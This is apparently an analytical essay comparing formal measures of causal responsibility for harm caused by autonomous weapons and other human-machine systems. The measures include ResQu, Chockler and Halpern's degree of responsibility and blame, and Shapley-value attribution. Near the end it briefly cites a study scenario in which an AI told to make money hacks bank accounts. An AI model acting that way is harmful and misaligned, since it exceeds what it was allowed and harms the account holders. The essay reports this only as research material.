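A transition table can list the person who answers for the switch at 4:25 without showing how much influence that person had. Some researchers have tried to quantify this influence as *causal responsibility*, which is how far someone's actions contributed to an outcome. They leave legal and moral responsibility to others. If a headquarters had put a junior officer in the "who answers" column, such a measure could help the officer prove that he or she could hardly have affected the result.

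### Uncertainty that the machine does not explain

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) bases its measure on *entropy*, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bit, because a guess of "heads" is nearly always right. Entropy is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed.

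For a weapon, the outcome is whether it attacks a given object. Douer and Meyer compare the total uncertainty about this with the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the automation sensed, concluded and recommended:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is the automation's part, H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The human share is 100 per cent if knowing Y does not reduce the uncertainty at all, and 0 if it removes the uncertainty completely.

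Suppose that software recommends attacking half of the objects it finds and sparing the rest. The hypothetical arrangements below differ only in what the operator does with each recommendation.

| What the operator does | Uncertainty left (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides manually, without regard to the software | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Departs from the recommendation at random in 5% of cases, whichever way it points | 0.29 | 1.00 | 29% |
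| Vetoes 5% of recommended attacks at random and never adds one | 0.14 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Always does the opposite of the recommendation | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Has no input after activation | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

The measure captures how far the outcome varies independently of the machine, whether through skill, carelessness or luck. An operator who departs from the recommendation in 5 per cent of cases has a share of 29 per cent, because nobody can predict which cases those will be. An operator who always does the opposite has a share of zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome. An operator who ignores the recommendation and tosses a coin has a share of 100 per cent. A high share is therefore no evidence of good supervision, as Douer and Meyer's experiments with students also suggested.

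### Better machines leave people a smaller share

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator rationally weighs the weapon's classification together with independent information and always makes the final decision. The result depends mainly on *detection sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from other objects.

| Machine's sensitivity relative to the person's | Human share |
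|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, and both poor | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both good | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

The operator's share can be much higher if their priorities differ greatly from the designers'. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the human share was below 10 per cent when both applied similar decision thresholds and 40–50 per cent when the thresholds differed more than tenfold. For example, an operator who considers civilian deaths far worse than the designers did will overrule even very accurate software.

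Douer and Meyer expect that, as machines improve, armed forces will have to choose between full autonomy and limits on automation, because the middle course keeps people in place mainly to satisfy regulations. Their measure could identify these nominal roles before armed forces field a weapon. But it would make a poor legal minimum, because if a treaty required a human share of at least 40 per cent, a manufacturer could comply by making the software worse.

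The model also gives the same share to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, because in both cases the person can decide either way. That holds only if time doesn't matter. If the operator faints, the attack doesn't happen with a human in the loop but goes ahead with a human on the loop. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model leaves out time and want later versions to include it, but the omission is serious when analysing a change of autonomy level.

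Averages can also hide a change in autonomy. Suppose operators fly a type of munition manually on 90 per cent of its flights, and jamming forces it to act alone on the other 10 per cent. If attacking and sparing a target are equally likely in both modes, the human share is 90 per cent over all flights but zero on the jammed ones. Anyone using the measure for a weapon with several modes should calculate the share separately for each.

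### Whether one act made the difference

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure for a single event. They start from the idea that an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and extend this to overlapping causes. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, no single vote is decisive, but any one of them would be if five other voters switched sides.

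They define the *degree of responsibility* as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. In the close vote, no other votes need to change, so each supporter scores 1/(1 + 0) = 1. In the unanimous vote, five others must change first, so each supporter scores 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

In the munition case, assume that the strike required all three people's contributions. Without the commander's authorisation, the munition would have broken off at 4:25. Without the operator's mark, it would have had nothing to pursue. With a higher threshold, the software would have rejected the second vehicle. In each case k is 0, so the commander, the operator and the engineer each score 1. The scores can add up to 3 because they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern likewise give 1 to each of two people who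 throw rocks at a bottle when both rocks are needed to break it.

The enemy soldier who jammed the link also scores 1. So does the civilian driver, if taking a different road would have left the munition without a match. Nobody would blame the driver for the strike, so a high score can at most show that someone's conduct is worth examining.

When any one commander's permission is enough, a headquarters could lower everyone's score by having more commanders give permission. Suppose two commanders had both permitted autonomous pursuit. Each would score 1/2, because one permission becomes decisive only if the other is withdrawn. With ten commanders, each would score 1/10. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law, by contrast, often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury.

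They suggest weighting some contributions more heavily than others, and give the example of two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold 999. They say each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and that weights would assign more to the person who dumped 900 pounds. But the porch would have held if either load had been absent, so both people score 1 by their definition, and their weighted formula also gives 1 to each. For the same reason, weights wouldn't give the commander and the engineer different scores.

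### What each person knew

Chockler and Halpern use a different measure, the *degree of blame*, to account for what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations that he or she considered possible before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

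The munition's commander may have known from tests that 2 per cent of launches end in a strike on a civilian vehicle after a lost link. The authorisation would be decisive in those cases and irrelevant in the rest, so the commander's degree of blame is 0.02. If that morning's reports of jamming, which the commander had not read, raised the risk to 20 per cent, the degree of blame relative to what the commander *should* have known is 0.20. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation and leave the choice to the court. The International Criminal Court and the Yugoslav tribunal differ in a similar way over what a commander must find out.

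Even a figure of 0.20 doesn't show whether the launch was wrong. A one-in-five risk might be defensible if the truck was about to deliver a weapon that would kill hundreds of people, but not if it was carrying blankets. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, and say that moral judgement needs both.

### Why one measure gives zero and the other gives one

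For the munition's last 25 seconds, Douer and Meyer's ResQu model gives people a share of zero, while Chockler and Halpern's measure gives three people a score of 1. Both results are correct under their own definitions. ResQu averages over many cases and measures the variation that the automation doesn't explain. If the model starts after activation, the commander's decision is already fixed, and the engineer's threshold counts as part of the automation. Chockler and Halpern look at one strike and ask what would have happened if any earlier decision had been different.

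The ResQu result for the same weapon changes if the model starts earlier, at the decision to activate autonomous pursuit. Suppose the commander activates it in half of all cases, and the software, if activated, would attack in half of all cases, independently of the commander's choice. An attack then happens in a quarter of cases, so the total uncertainty about whether one happens is 0.81 bit. Someone who knows that the software would not attack has no uncertainty left, but someone who knows that it would attack still has 1 bit, because the outcome then depends only on whether the commander activates pursuit. The average is 0.5 bit, so the human share is 0.5/0.81, or 62 per cent.

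The human share also falls as the commander's decision becomes easier to predict. If the commander activates the software in 99 per cent of cases, the share drops to about 4 per cent. A commander who signs every request unread would therefore have a smaller share than one who considers each launch carefully. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the careless commander would still score 1 for every fatal strike that depended on the authorisation, so that measure suits an inquiry better.

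Douer and Meyer agree that an average cannot determine each party's share in a particular incident. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they propose two other measures for that purpose. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person and how much from the machine. The other compares the expected value of what the person did with that of the best available choice, given what the person knew.

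In one example, a system raises an alarm that, taken alone, makes a real threat 72 per cent likely. The operator has seen evidence that, taken alone, makes a threat only 1 per cent likely. Combined correctly, the alarm and the evidence make it 8 per cent likely. The operator ignores the alarm, but the threat is real. By these measures, the operator supplied 79 per cent of the information and acted entirely reasonably, despite the bad outcome.

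This separates a bad decision from bad luck, which neither the ResQu share nor Chockler and Halpern's score can do. The munition's operator made no decision at 4:40, so there is none to assess, and Douer and Meyer put a person's contribution at zero when the system alone chose and carried out the action. The commander's decision to launch could be assessed, but only after someone had valued the truck and civilian lives in the same unit.

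The choice of unit affects the formula's reasonableness score more than it should. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the worse of two nearly equal options scores 78 per cent. Multiplying every value by ten would leave the ranking of the options unchanged but reduce that score to below 10 per cent. A lawyer could therefore choose a unit that makes a close decision look either sensible or reckless.

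### Dividing blame when several agents act in turn

Giving every party a score of 1 does not help a claims office divide the cost of compensation. Game theorists often divide a joint result with the *Shapley value*, which averages the difference each party makes when it is added to the group, over every order in which the parties could be added. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to systems in which several agents act over time and chance affects the results.

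In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they collide. If they had braked, the snow would still have kept the first car from stopping 20 per cent of the time, and the second 60 per cent.

| Which cars brake | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Only the first | 20% |
| Only the second | 60% |
| Both | 12% |

The first car's failure to brake adds 80 percentage points to the risk if the second car doesn't brake either, and 48 points if it does. The average is 64, so the first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64. For the second car, the differences are 40 and 8 points, which gives 0.24. The first car bears more because its brakes were more likely to work. The two scores add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, because even the best possible driving would have left that much risk.

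The same method applies to the munition's engineer and commander. Suppose that, once the link and the truck are lost, the risk of striking a civilian vehicle is 30 per cent with the low threshold, 10 per cent with a higher one, and zero if the commander never permits autonomous pursuit. The commander's permission adds 30 percentage points with the low threshold and 10 with the higher one, for an average of 20. The low threshold adds 20 points if the commander permits pursuit and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. The commander's share is therefore twice the engineer's. The ratio would be the same if the engineer had lied to the commander about the threshold.

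Mu and Najib calculate these differences by assuming that everyone else would have done whatever made the harm least likely. This is reasonable at a junction, where braking delays a driver by a few seconds. But an air-defence crew can best avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing, so the method would count every shot that carried this risk against the crew, even one that saved a city. Their agents can weigh rewards against responsibility when choosing what to do, but the responsibility score itself does not include benefits.

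Other ways of dividing blame give different answers. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) found this by comparing several methods for teams whose earlier decisions affect later ones. One of them, *marginal contribution*, assigns each agent the improvement it could have achieved alone. The table applies three methods to two versions of the munition case, and compares only the two commanders in the second.

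| Method | Three acts, all necessary | Two permissions, either sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Marginal contribution | 1 each | 0 each |

With marginal contribution, neither of the two commanders gets any blame, because neither could have prevented the strike alone. The Shapley value avoids this and always divides exactly the blame available. But Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can assign an agent more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's results. Their own method avoids this flaw but leaves some blame unassigned. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a related objection to the Shapley value, that agents who contribute more to a task may receive more blame. A drone unit could receive the most blame simply because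 it flew most of the missions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a rule for missing evidence, *Blackstone consistency*, named after the English jurist's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this rule, nobody may receive more blame merely because investigators don't know exactly how the agents behaved. This would protect the munition's operator from guesses about data that the explosion destroyed, but it would also reward an armed force for keeping poor records unless that carried a separate penalty.

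The order of decisions can affect a party's share of responsibility as much as the method of measuring it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) treats people as responsible only if they had an alternative that would have prevented the outcome, and finds that in group decisions this often leaves a gap, with nobody responsible. In its example of two factories, three combinations of decisions produce this gap, and Jiang and Naumov repeat the analysis for a case in which one factory decides after the other. Someone who decides later may know what the others have done and be able to prevent the outcome. In the munition case, that would be the operator, who could have called off the attack until 4:20. A rule that assigns responsibility to the last person with an option therefore tends to pick out the person nearest the weapon, who may have had the least reason to expect trouble.

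### From a causal score to a finding of fault

Causation is only part of fault. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a 2022 framework with nine factors, including causality, role, knowledge, foreseeability, capability and intent. A prosecutor who had proved that the commander's authorisation was decisive would still have to prove the required state of mind, which none of these scores measures.

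People who judge an incident may not assign blame in proportion to the measured shares, so an operator with a ResQu share of 5 per cent can't count on receiving 5 per cent of the blame. In experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), participants shifted responsibility for a shared moral failure towards the human member of a human-AI team. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a case in which one party tells another to make money and the other hacks bank accounts to do it. Participants tended to rate the human as more of a cause and more to blame, even when the human and the AI swapped roles. The surveys on autonomous weapons found some leniency towards people when a machine had made the choice, so the effect may depend on the scenario.

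The scores also need probabilities that armed forces seldom have. The ResQu model assumes that the person, the machine and their surroundings behave in a stable pattern, which analysts can learn by watching for long enough. An enemy has good reason to break that pattern. In Douer and Meyer's alarm example, a fifth of all objects are real threats, so the alarm alone makes a threat 72 per cent likely. If only 1 in 100 were real, that figure would fall to about 9 per cent. A share calculated for the Patriot crews of 2003 from the expected mix of missiles and friendly aircraft would have been badly wrong.

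Douer and Meyer answer that analysts can test how much the result depends on their assumptions, and that a rough ratio between the person's and the machine's abilities is often enough. This approach works well for comparing two designs. If one leaves the operator with a share of 2–10 per cent and the other with 40–60 per cent, the exact figures hardly matter. It works less well after an incident, when people may dispute the ratio itself because dust or smoke affected the camera and the operator's eyes to different degrees.

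A low human share could also excuse the wrong people. Douer and Meyer want their measure to protect operators from liability for outcomes they barely influenced, and it could do that. But their model has only two parties, the operator and the automation, so it assigns everything the operator did not contribute to the automation, which cannot be held responsible. An armed force could then present a human share of zero as proof that no person was responsible, although people wrote the software, set its threshold, bought it and sent it where jamming was likely.

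Chockler and Halpern's measure is better suited to finding these people, because investigators can include any earlier decision in the model. But they have to think of including it, and whoever chooses what to include may have a stake in the result. If the model for the munition includes only the operator and the commander, investigators will not calculate a score for the engineer or for the official who approved a weapon that nobody could stop after it lost its link. An inquiry that finds an operator's share to be zero should therefore also examine the decisions that made it zero.
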